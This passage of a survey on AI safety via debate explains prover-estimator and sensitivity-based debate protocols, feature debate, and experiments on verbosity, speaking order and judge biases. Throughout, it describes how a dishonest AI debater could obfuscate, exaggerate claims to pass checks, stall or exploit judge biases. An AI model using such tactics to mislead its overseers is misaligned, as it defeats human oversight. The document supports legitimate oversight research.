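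Both guarantees also assume that the judge's answers are right. Another reader of the 2025 account, Charlie Steiner, imagined a judge who believes claims that sound positive and doubts claims that sound negative. Suppose the judge accepts "ninety patients in a hundred survive" and rejects "ten patients in a hundred die". The prover can start with the first claim and lead the debate to the second. If the estimator gives both claims the same probability, it disagrees with the judge about one of them, and if it gives them different probabilities, it is inconsistent. Irving replied that biases like this can make even the complete argument unsafe, before it is shortened into a debate. UK AISI's open problems include whether the estimator could block questions that exploit such biases.

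Soundness holds on average over the questions used in training, so a prover can still gain from giving a wrong answer to a particular question if such cases are rare enough. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* treats this as one of the protocol's main limitations, along with its reliance on an estimator that adapts to the prover.

### An attempt with language models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play the prover and the estimator. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the judge. Each debate was about whether a proposed answer to a question from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, was correct. They updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch.

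Neither role improved reliably. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimates were all close to 50%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds of updates took four days, and the results were no more encouraging.

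Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that are good in theory don't necessarily give models something they can learn from, and they describe the problem as structural. Their experiment can't clearly distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that the models were too weak to split a claim sensibly. They list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts among their limitations.

The training also differed from the protocol. The estimator learned from the judge's verdicts on individual sub-claims, whereas in the protocol the judge answers only at the end and the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Guan and Hou included no deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol achieves its main purpose of stopping obfuscation.

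In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment with more capable models but a different game. They trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. The two roles were unequal, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras recommend, but the critic gave no probabilities and the debate did not narrow to a sub-claim.

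Pfau has suggested a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue, before a judge who can't see it, about whether the proof relies on another particular theorem. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the logic wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for such claims would look like.

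## Rejecting arguments that depend too much on single steps

In prover-estimator debate, a prover with an unstable argument earns almost nothing, but no one can tell from the payoff that instability was the reason. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen (October 2026), presents a protocol in which one debater can object that the other's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the objection is correct, the argument loses, even if its conclusion is true.

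### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to sub-claims, such as a majority vote. The organisers also set a sensitivity limit, ρ, and the number of times the debate will narrow, d.

1. Alice answers the question.
2. She splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. If her answers don't lead to her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
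3. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, he shows this and Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to that sub-claim in the same way.
5. After d splits, the judge answers the remaining question directly. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's.

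Suppose Alice claims in a social science paper that one of her statistical assumptions is justified because most published studies support it, and she says that 66 of 99 studies do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misreported at least 17 of those 66, because 16 errors would still leave a majority of 50. If Bob draws one of the 66 at random, his chance of picking a misreported study is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%.

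If Alice says that 50 of the 99 studies support the assumption, a single misreported study could reverse her conclusion. A random draw would find that study only 2% of the time, so Alice loses when Bob points this out.

An honest Bob only does a calculation and makes a random draw, so he can handle even an obfuscated argument without knowing the subject.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The quantity Bob calculates is called *fractional block sensitivity*. A *sensitive block* is a group of sub-claims whose answers would reverse the conclusion if they all changed. When 66 of 99 studies support a claim, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block.

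Suppose Alice's conclusion is wrong and she wants to hide her errors. She puts them in a sensitive block picked at random, choosing the odds so that even the sub-claim most likely to be wrong has as low a chance of being wrong as possible. If that chance is one in four, the fractional block sensitivity is 4.

Formally, it is the answer to a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0, and

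maximise the sum of all the w_B,

so that, for every sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

In the example, each block's weight counts once for each of its 17 studies, and the total across all 66 studies can be at most 66. The block weights therefore sum to at most 66/17, or about 3.9. Giving every block of 17 the same weight reaches this maximum.

Bob gets his probabilities from the *dual*, a companion problem with the same answer. It gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of at least 0, and

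minimises the sum of all the t_i,

so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

Bob draws each sub-claim with probability proportional to its t_i. Every sensitive block has a weight of at least 1, and the total weight is at most ρ, so he has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a sub-claim from the block that contains the errors.

| Alice's claim | Errors needed to reverse it | Sensitivity | Bob's chance of drawing an error |
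|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 studies support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 support it | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 55 of 99 support it | 6 | 9.2 | 11% |
| 50 of 99 support it | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Every one of n steps holds | 1 | n | 1/n |

The weights can be unequal. Suppose a document is authentic if a laboratory test is right and at least two of three experts are right. The test gets a weight of 1 and each expert gets 1/2, so the sensitivity is 2.5. Bob draws the test 40% of the time and each expert 20% of the time. If the test is wrong, he finds the error 40% of the time, and if two experts are wrong, he also finds one of their errors 40% of the time.

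An argument has high sensitivity, and is difficult for Bob to check, when any one of many steps could bring it down. An argument that rests entirely on one sub-claim has a sensitivity of 1, the lowest possible, because Bob knows exactly where to look.

Fractional block sensitivity comes from research on how much of an input an algorithm has to read. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, note that it is within a constant factor of a measure of how many bits a randomised checker must read to verify a claimed result. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that, under the revised definition of stability, an argument is ρ-stable at a given split if and only if its fractional block sensitivity there is at most ρ.

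### Sixty-four debates for one mistake

Suppose the limit is 4, the debate narrows three times, and Alice's answer is false. If she passes Bob's check, her errors must include a sensitive block, so Bob draws a false answer at least a quarter of the time. Alice then has to defend that false answer, and the same reasoning applies again. After three splits, the judge faces a false answer at least

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64

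of the time. A dishonest Alice can therefore win 63 single debates out of 64. But the organisers can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. The chance that she survives k debates is at most (63/64)^k, which falls to about 5% after 190.

With 99 sub-claims at each split, the full argument has 99³, or 970,299, questions at the bottom, and the judge answers only 190 of them. Li and colleagues point out that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the judge's 190 questions to one, but Alice would have to write out the whole argument. Here she answers 297 sub-claims in each debate.

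An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses if she can answer every sub-claim and the judge is always right. Judge errors matter more as the number of debates grows. If the judge gets a random 1% of questions wrong, an honest Alice has about a 15% chance of getting through 190 debates without losing.

The number of debates depends on ρ^d, so a less stable argument can need as many debates as a stable one if it is shallower. A sensitivity of 8 with two splits also gives 1 chance in 64. Beth Barnes made a similar point in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account of the earlier protocol. She said that stability and compactness trade off, and that what matters is how quickly the debate yields evidence about who is dishonest.

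Splitting a long chain of steps into stages doesn't improve Bob's chance of reaching a single faulty step. Alice could repeatedly halve a chain of 1,024 steps over ten rounds. Each split would have a sensitivity of only 2, but Bob's chance of reaching the faulty step would still be 1 in 1,024. If the sensitivity of each split is limited to 4 and Alice has three splits, the longest chain she can defend has 64 steps.

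### What changes from prover-estimator debate

The new protocol's soundness guarantee applies to each question, while the earlier protocol's holds only on average across questions. If Alice's answer to a question is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of exposing it, however unusual the question is.

The July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* states the belief that an average-case analysis is necessary. But only three months later, Brown-Cohen published a protocol without this limitation, together with Li, Xun and Chen, who had found and fixed the error in the earlier paper's main theorem.

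The other improvement is that Bob can use the same strategy against every Alice, whereas a good estimator has to adapt to the prover. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins whatever Bob does. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a *dominant strategy*, meaning one that is best however the opponent plays. They expect this to make training much more stable, but they report no experiments.

Bob's calculation is also simpler than constructing a good estimator, though it isn't always easy. An argument with q sub-claims can have up to 2^q blocks, which is about 1,000 for ten sub-claims but more than 10^29 for 99. A majority vote has a simple formula, but a more complicated rule may not.

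Honesty is the best strategy only if Alice has a stable argument for the truth. Suppose 50 of the 99 studies support the assumption. If Alice reports this honestly, she loses every time. If she exaggerates and says 66, she passes the sensitivity check. In a debate with one split, she then loses only when Bob draws one of the 16 studies she misreported, so she wins about 76% of the time. Repeating the debate 11 times would reduce her chance of winning all of them to about 5%, but a system rewarded after each debate might still learn to exaggerate.

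Developers could let Alice decline to answer, and reward this slightly more than a lie that they will probably catch. Either way, they should not treat Alice's defeat as proof that her answer is false. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats instability in prover-estimator debate as a reason for the protocol to give no answer. Giving no answer is safe, but the protocol becomes much less useful if a large share of the relevant questions are unstable.

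### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the number of questions can't fall much further if the judge is a *black box*, meaning that a protocol can ask the judge questions but can't use knowledge of how the judge arrives at the answers.

In the proof, Bob is honest and works with the judge, and they can see every sub-claim in the argument and communicate freely with Alice. Even with this help, if the sensitivity is at least 4, some sensitive block receives at most a quarter of their questions however they spread them, and the errors could all be in that block. The same is true inside each false sub-claim, so after three splits, m questions have at most an m/64 chance of finding an error.

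The checkers need at least 58 questions (0.9 × 64 = 57.6) to be right 95% of the time, whether Alice's claim is true or false. The protocol needs about 190, so a better one could save roughly two-thirds of the questions at most. This limit applies to every argument with that sensitivity, not just the hardest ones.

The result relies on the judge's answers being unrelated to each other. In the proof, the answers in one block can all change while every other answer stays the same. Real people's answers are more predictable. Someone who rejects a study because its sample is too small will probably reject other studies for the same reason. A protocol that used such patterns might need fewer questions.

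Bob's own knowledge might help too. In the proof, he learns about errors only from the judge's answers, but a real opponent may recognise a false sub-claim immediately. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. They think it implausible that anyone could adapt the classical methods for checking computer programs, because that would essentially require reading "the code" of human judgement. The single-question check that Chen and colleagues built on low-degree polynomials illustrates what more knowledge about the judge could make possible.

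### Moral verdicts

Some moral verdicts rest on many considerations that mostly agree. For example, Alice says a doctor should have told a patient about a serious diagnosis, and lists nine considerations, eight of which favour telling. If the majority decides, four of the eight would have to be wrong to reverse the verdict. The sensitivity is 8/4 = 2, which is below a limit of 4.

If five considerations favour telling and four count against it, the sensitivity is 5, which is above the limit of 4, so Alice loses. With many considerations, this limit amounts to requiring about two-thirds of them to be on the same side. Alice therefore loses on close dilemmas whichever answer she defends, and these may be the questions people most want help with.

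In such cases, the organisers could instead ask roughly how many considerations favour an option. Suppose 50 of 99 considerations favour one option. Alice can't defend either option, but she can defend the claim that between 25 and 75 considerations favour it. It would take at least 26 errors in the same direction to make that claim false, so its sensitivity is 99/26, or about 3.8. The debate could then establish that the two options are closely balanced without deciding between them.

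A dishonest debater can also exploit the counting of considerations. "The patient asked for the truth", "the patient had a right to know" and "the doctor owed the patient an answer" might be three considerations or one consideration in different words. Alice can turn a close case into a clear majority by dividing the points on one side more finely. Every item on her list may be true, in which case Bob would find nothing wrong by drawing items at random.

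The agreed rule can reject a misleading list only if people can recognise that the list is misleading. According to AISI's research agenda page *Computational Complexity Theory*, it is hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent, and the right test may differ between experimental results and abstract arguments in philosophy.

According to the same agenda, most computations in practice include at least one unstable point. For instance, a debater may first explain what the question means, and a mistake there can make everything that follows wrong. Each such extra step adds 1 to the sensitivity. If 66 of 99 considerations support a verdict but all 99 also depend on one interpretation of "should", the sensitivity rises from 3.9 to 4.9, and the argument fails.

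Long deductive arguments do badly unless a computer can check the steps, because every step has to hold. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use debate for the rest. In a moral argument, a computer could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, leaving only the premises to debate.

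### Three premises and a sensitivity of three

Sixteen rounds of the mere addition argument contain 32 comparisons when written out case by case, and a single split into all of them has a sensitivity of at least 32. But the argument's premises can also be stated as general principles, as Rocché does in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*. One of these principles is that, of two populations of the same size, the one with both higher average wellbeing and more equality is better. This covers the levelling step in every round.

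An argument with three general premises has a sensitivity of only 3, so it passes. Bob draws each premise a third of the time, or the judge can consider all three. Either way, the disputed premise is easy to find, but the judge still has to decide whether it is true.

*Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion* reports a survey in which 14 people gave probabilities for the premises of Huemer's version of the argument. The medians were 85.5% for the adding premise, 90% for the levelling premise and 98% for transitivity. Someone who held all three median views should give the Repugnant Conclusion a probability of at least 73.5%, but the median among the six people who also gave a probability for it was 27.5%.

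The averages don't conflict in this way, because those for the premises imply a probability of at least 35% for the conclusion, and its average was 37.5%. The sample is also far too small to show what people generally believe. But it shows how a judge could find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion.

If Alice splits the adding premise into 1,000 kinds of case to make it easier to judge, all of them must support it, because the premise says that adding good lives *never* makes an outcome worse. The sensitivity is then 1,000. Claiming that most cases support the premise would pass the check but wouldn't establish "never".

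The judge could instead consider what follows from rejecting the premise. The encyclopedia article *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) mentions average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare and so counts A+ as worse than A. But this theory also counts adding miserable people as an improvement if they are less miserable than the average. For example, if everyone's life is at −100, adding the same number of people at −50 raises the average to −75. Other ways of avoiding the conclusion, such as giving up transitivity, also have counterintuitive results. Comparing these results is a much larger task than answering one small question.

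Bob can't help with this task because the rules give him no turn to make a counterargument. He can't say that Z is obviously worse than A or point out that the judge's answers conflict. Prover-estimator debate also lacks counterarguments, and AISI lists restoring them as an open problem.

### Which moral theories the rule favours

The rule may seem to favour theories that weigh many considerations over theories that derive everything from a principle. *Sequence vs. cluster thinking* describes a similar contrast, which Holden Karnofsky introduced. *Sequence thinking* has the form "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X", and each added step makes it more sensitive to mistakes. *Cluster thinking* combines many perspectives, so it can tolerate a few mistakes.

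But a theory with one principle can also do well. A debater who holds that only total welfare matters can rank B above A with just two sub-claims, that the outcome with more total welfare is better and that B has more, so the sensitivity is 2. A theory that weighs 99 considerations does worse whenever those considerations are closely divided.

The rule has a clearer effect on theories with absolute prohibitions. Suppose a theory forbids any action that violates someone's rights, and a town wants to build a road that affects 1,000 residents. To show that the road is forbidden, Alice has to name only one resident whose rights it violates, so her argument has a sensitivity of 1. If she argues that the road is permitted, she has to claim that it respects the rights of all 1,000, which raises the sensitivity to 1,000. Under the rule, she can win by arguing truthfully if the road is forbidden,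 but not if it is permitted.

Theories that require people to take the best available action have a similar asymmetry. To show that one of 21 options is the best, Alice must claim that it is at least as good as each of the other 20, which gives a sensitivity of 20. To show that it isn't the best, she needs only one better option. A theory based on the balance of considerations doesn't have this asymmetry, because a two-thirds majority is equally stable whether it is for or against an action.

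Alice can often avoid high sensitivity by replacing many specific claims with one general claim. In the road example, she could say that the town's compensation scheme protects everyone's rights. Her argument then passes, but the judge has to decide whether money can make up for losing a home, and whether that is true for all 1,000 residents.

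## Longer debates, speaking order and unequal roles

The protocols described so far try to spare the judge from reading a whole argument. A simpler way to help a complicated case is to change how long the debaters speak, their order or their roles. The obvious change is to allow more words, but the dishonest debater gets them too, and the extra words help the honest debater only if the judge learns something from them.

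### How many rounds a question needs

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes a mathematical model called *feature debate*, in which a debate can be too short for its question. The world consists of separate facts, or *features*. The debaters know all of them, while the judge knows only how likely each one is.

1. Both debaters answer the question with a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a claim is true.
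2. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature.
3. The judge updates on these features using the rules of probability, but ignores the fact that the debaters chose which ones to reveal.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief gets the higher score.

The debaters in the model never lie about a feature. The judge can check any one feature, so a debater who lied would lose once the opponent pointed out the lie.

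Suppose the question is whether all ten fire doors in a building work, and they do. The judge thinks each door has an independent 50% chance of working. The honest debater reveals that one more door works each round, while the dishonest debater reveals facts about the carpets.

| Rounds | Judge's probability that all ten doors work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 3% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

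Ten rounds are enough because the honest debater can reveal every relevant fact without help from the opponent. Kovařík and Carey prove that this holds whenever the question depends on no more features than there are rounds. They also prove that one round too few can leave the judge badly wrong. If the judge thought each door had only a 1% chance of working, they would be 99% sure of the wrong answer after nine rounds.

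The scoring makes this worse in training because debaters do best by predicting the judge's final belief. In a five-round debate with the 50% judge, two well-trained systems would both answer 3%, despite having the information that every door works.

Kovařík and Carey call questions like this *unfair*, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. They also describe *unstable* debates, such as one about whether an odd number of committee members voted yes. A judge who thinks each vote was equally likely to go either way stays at 50% until the last vote is revealed. If the judge instead expects almost everyone to have voted no, each yes vote revealed swings the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other.

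A dishonest debater can also stall with distracting evidence. For example, the dishonest debater reveals that an inspector found a fault in door 4, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal that someone repaired it the next day. In a harder version, the honest debater needs several turns to answer one accusation.

In a real debate, though not in the model, the honest debater can claim that all ten doors work and challenge the opponent to name one that doesn't, which is how recursion shortens a debate. Kovařík and Carey think such claims are probably critical to debate's success. The ten-round requirement therefore applies mainly when the judge won't treat the opponent's failure to name a broken door as evidence.

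A debate can also be shorter when later facts matter less. Suppose each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and each turn reveals one binary digit of a feature. Kovařík and Carey prove that the error after N rounds is then at most 1/2^⌊√N⌋ of the largest possible difference between answers, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. This limit is an eighth of that difference after nine rounds and a thirty-second after 25.

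### A few strong points against many weak ones

The length of a debate can determine which kind of case wins. Suppose two debaters argue about whether a certain author wrote an unsigned letter. The "no" side has three strong pieces of evidence, each multiplying the judge's odds in its favor by 4. The "yes" side has twenty weak pieces, each multiplying the odds in its favor by 1.5. The pieces are independent, and the judge starts at even odds.

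| Rounds | Strength of "no" | Strength of "yes" | Judge's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4³ = 64 | 1.5³ ≈ 3.4 | 19 to 1 for "no" |
| 20 | 4³ = 64 | 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325 | 52 to 1 for "yes" |

The judge reasons correctly about every piece of evidence in both debates. The judge reaches the wrong answer in the three-round debate only because it ends before the "yes" side has finished.

Kovařík and Carey suggest a way to tell when a debate of this kind can safely stop early. If both debaters start with their strongest evidence, nothing they say later can be stronger than what they have just said. After three rounds, the "yes" side could still multiply the odds by 1.5 in each of the remaining 17 rounds, or by about 985 in all, so the judge should continue. If only three rounds remained, that side could multiply the odds by at most 3.4, not enough to overcome 19 to 1.

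### What happened when debates got longer

The first experiments with people on difficult reading questions used very short debates. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer. These arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole passage. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

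Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with a more flexible format. Most of their debaters were members of New York University's debate team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of verified quotation from a science fiction story the judge could not read. Between rounds, the judge could ask questions and continue or end the debate.

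The comparison was *consultancy*, in which one expert argues unopposed for an assigned answer that is correct half the time. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Judges had a reason not to let a debate drag on. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × t,

where p is the probability they gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they continued. One more round cost about as much as lowering p from 83% to 80%, so it was worthwhile only if the judge expected to learn more than that.

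Michael and colleagues changed several things at once, so the improvement on the earlier experiments may not be due to the extra rounds alone. In the 2022 experiments, judges could not question the debaters, and they could skim the passage for 90 seconds, which may have taught them as much as the arguments did. In the 2023 format, debaters never knew whether another round was coming, so they always had to expect that a false claim could be answered.

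The wrong verdicts give somewhat more direct evidence about length. In a quarter of them, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could reply to the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and stopped immediately. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. However, the two situations account for only about eight debates. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and more rounds would help there only if they led the debater to search the story better.

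More turns don't necessarily add information. When GPT-4, a language model from 2023, replaced the human debaters, debates lasted 3.8 rounds, but judges were right only 78% of the time, about the same as in consultancy with the same model. About 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes two experiments that used language models as debaters. By its account, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who could not see the text, and that letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains over consultancy. A debate about a hidden text gives the judge evidence as well as arguments, so extra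 turns probably help more there.

Later results on length are mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three language models discussed graduate-level science questions and then voted. In a pilot test of 50 questions, most of the improvement came in the first four rounds. This shows how quickly the models persuade one another, but because there was no separate judge, it doesn't show how much a judge needs to read.

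An extra turn helped most clearly in the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a model solved mathematics problems and criticised the solutions. They deliberately weakened the judge and compared three formats. The judge was least accurate when it saw only the solution, more accurate when a critic replied, and most accurate when the solver could then answer the critic. With that extra turn, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the ordinary judge was when the exchange ended with the critic's reply.

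### An extra reason and other ways to sway a judge

A longer case can also win because it looks more thorough. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), a preregistered study, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data. They used four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The debaters took turns presenting the facts, arguing their case and replying.

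Liu and colleagues wrote one ordinary debate for each story. They then made 16 altered versions of each, changing how one side argued and leaving the other side's text unchanged. This gave 68 debates in all. Of the 400 people who each judged one debate, 369 passed the checks on attention and reading speed.

| Change to one side's case | What the debater did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points |
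|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Added a second reason with supporting facts | 11.1 |
| Anchoring | Presented an early point as the starting point and kept returning to it | 9.2 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in technical or legal language | 7.2 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a faulty form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 |

Together, the four changes shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), but none was statistically significant on its own. The interval for verbosity was −0.8 to 22.3 points, so the study doesn't show that length alone sways judges.

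What Liu and colleagues call verbosity was a second reason rather than padding. It raised the planned length of the argument and reply from eight sentences to twelve. A judge who finds two reasons more convincing than one isn't obviously making a mistake. The opponent's text stayed the same, so nobody answered the added reason. In a real debate, an opponent could attack it, which might shrink the longer version's advantage.

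Compared with the ordinary debates, the changes seem to have helped only the second speaker, so the comparison is less clear than the overall result suggests. The first speaker won 71% of the votes when neither side's case was altered (the ordinary debates), 67% when the first speaker's case was altered, and 50% when the second speaker's was. However, only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so the difference between 71% and 67% could easily be chance.

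Only 30% of judges correctly said which side was using the changes. These judges chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Warning judges about long or technical arguments might therefore make them more suspicious without making them more accurate, since the honest debater may be the one making those arguments.

### Who speaks first

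Researchers disagree about which speaker has the advantage. Carro and colleagues had debaters write simultaneously because earlier evidence suggested that judges favour the second speaker. Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Their judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% of the time when the honest debater spoke second.

However, the honest debater spoke first in the same two stories every time, and these also seem to have been the easier stories. Among participants who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on these two, and 51% and 29% on the others. The same pattern could therefore appear even if speaking order had no effect.

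The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues is a cleaner test because it used the same images in both speaking orders. The table gives the honest program's win rates.

| Pixels revealed | Dishonest program commits to one digit | Honest program first | Honest program second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |

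Going second always helped, but it helped much more in debates where the dishonest program could keep changing its answer, which were also the debates where the honest side did worst. The feature-debate model predicts a similar link between order effects and error. If perfect debaters can move the judge's final belief from 40% to 70% by swapping places, at least one of those beliefs must be 15 points or more from the truth. Kovařík and Carey therefore suggest treating a large order effect as a warning that the debate isn't leading the judge to the truth.

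Finding no order effect when the speakers swap is less reassuring, because the debate may still be too short. The five-round debate about fire doors is too short, yet the judge ends up at 3% whoever speaks first.

Irving and colleagues propose three remedies for an unfair speaking order. Both debaters can write at the same time, although this may make the game noisier and harder to learn. They can debate twice, once in each order, and the judge can decide who did better overall, but this doubles the amount the judge has to read. Finally, the judge can give the disadvantaged speaker bonus points, like those the second player gets in Go. The judge then has to score the debaters rather than just name a winner, and the organisers have to know how large the advantage is.

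Simultaneous turns don't solve the problem of the last turn, because both debaters can make bolder claims in the final round when they know that nobody will reply. Michael and colleagues avoided some of this problem by letting the judge decide when to stop. They also found that the dishonest debater often took longer to write, so they showed the judge the speeches only after both had arrived.

Besides speaking at different times, the sides may have unequal tasks, since attacking a case may be easier than building one. Barnes and colleagues report that the researcher Evan Hubinger was concerned about this because it is known to happen in policy debate, a form of competitive debating. This was one reason their structured rules make both sides build an argument and raise objections. A dishonest debater then can't only attack, and must also present a case that the opponent can attack. The rules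 give both sides the same tasks and the same 250-character limit, but one side's case may still be harder to state.

### A critic who is free to agree

Experiments often assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. This makes it easy to measure how often honesty wins, but someone always has to argue for a falsehood. In the game Irving and colleagues proposed, debaters choose their own answers.

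Letting one debater choose an answer first and making the other disagree can show the judge who is probably right. If the first debater is right 80% of the time, the second can be right at most 20%. A judge who knows who chose first could therefore ignore the arguments, side with the first debater, and be right 80% of the time. Organisers can hide the order, but debaters may find ways to reveal it.

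In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal do not require the debaters to disagree. A *proposer* solves a problem and defends the solution. A *critic*, played by the same model, says whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The debaters can both win or both lose.

They compared this format with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic. The scores below give equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

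| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions to the judge) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

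In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the two speeches instead of checking the solution. For example, among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one.

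The main benefit was that judges approved wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairs, while rejecting correct solutions about as often as before. This matters for easily argued claims because a proposer that explains a wrong answer well can persuade a judge who hears nobody else.

But a critic who is free to agree can also miss the mistake. Most of the critics' errors were approvals of wrong solutions. When that happens, the judge hears two speakers in favour of the wrong answer and none against it. An assigned opponent would have looked for an objection, but it would also have invented objections to correct solutions.

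Letting the debaters reply to each other made almost no difference in the three successful pairs, where judges reached the same verdict with and without the replies 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues did find a benefit from an extra turn, but they found it with a deliberately weakened judge during training, whereas *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured only single verdicts by models that received no training. A developer who wants one verdict with little computation can probably stop after the first criticism. Stopping there may be a mistake in training, where the debaters adapt to whatever the judge fails to question.

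### Giving one side more

If one side needs more words, organisers could give it more. No published experiment appears to have given one debater a larger word limit or more computing power to make up for a harder case.

The closest test of unequal length is the verbosity condition in the detective study, where one side had room for an extra reason. The honest debater had that room in half of those debates and the dishonest debater in the other half, and the estimated shift was towards whichever side had it. The closest test of unequal computing power is a check by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, who used two independent consultants instead of one. On programming problems, they found that the additional one-sided argument did not close the gap with debate.

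Equal computing power can be unfair too. A reader of Irving and colleagues objected that debate seems to put answers with many weak lines of support at a disadvantage. Suppose Alice and Bob each have ten hours. Alice studies ten lines of evidence for one hour each. Bob can pick five, spend two hours on each, and attack the one where Alice was most overconfident. Alice might reply that she did as well as anyone could in the time, but to assess that reply, the judge would need to know what good reasoning under a time limit looks like.

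Adjusting unequal word limits until each side wins half of its debates would defeat their purpose. If the honest debater wins 70% of the time because the evidence is on that side, the adjustment would give the dishonest debater more words until the verdict was right only half the time.

Organisers could instead set the limits by the form of the claim. A debater who says that all ten fire doors work has ten things to support, while one who says that a door is broken only has to name it. If the rule allows one sentence per door, the first debater gets ten sentences and the second gets one, which is enough to identify a broken door. Organisers can apply this rule without knowing who is right, but it is less useful when people disagree about how many separate claims an answer contains.

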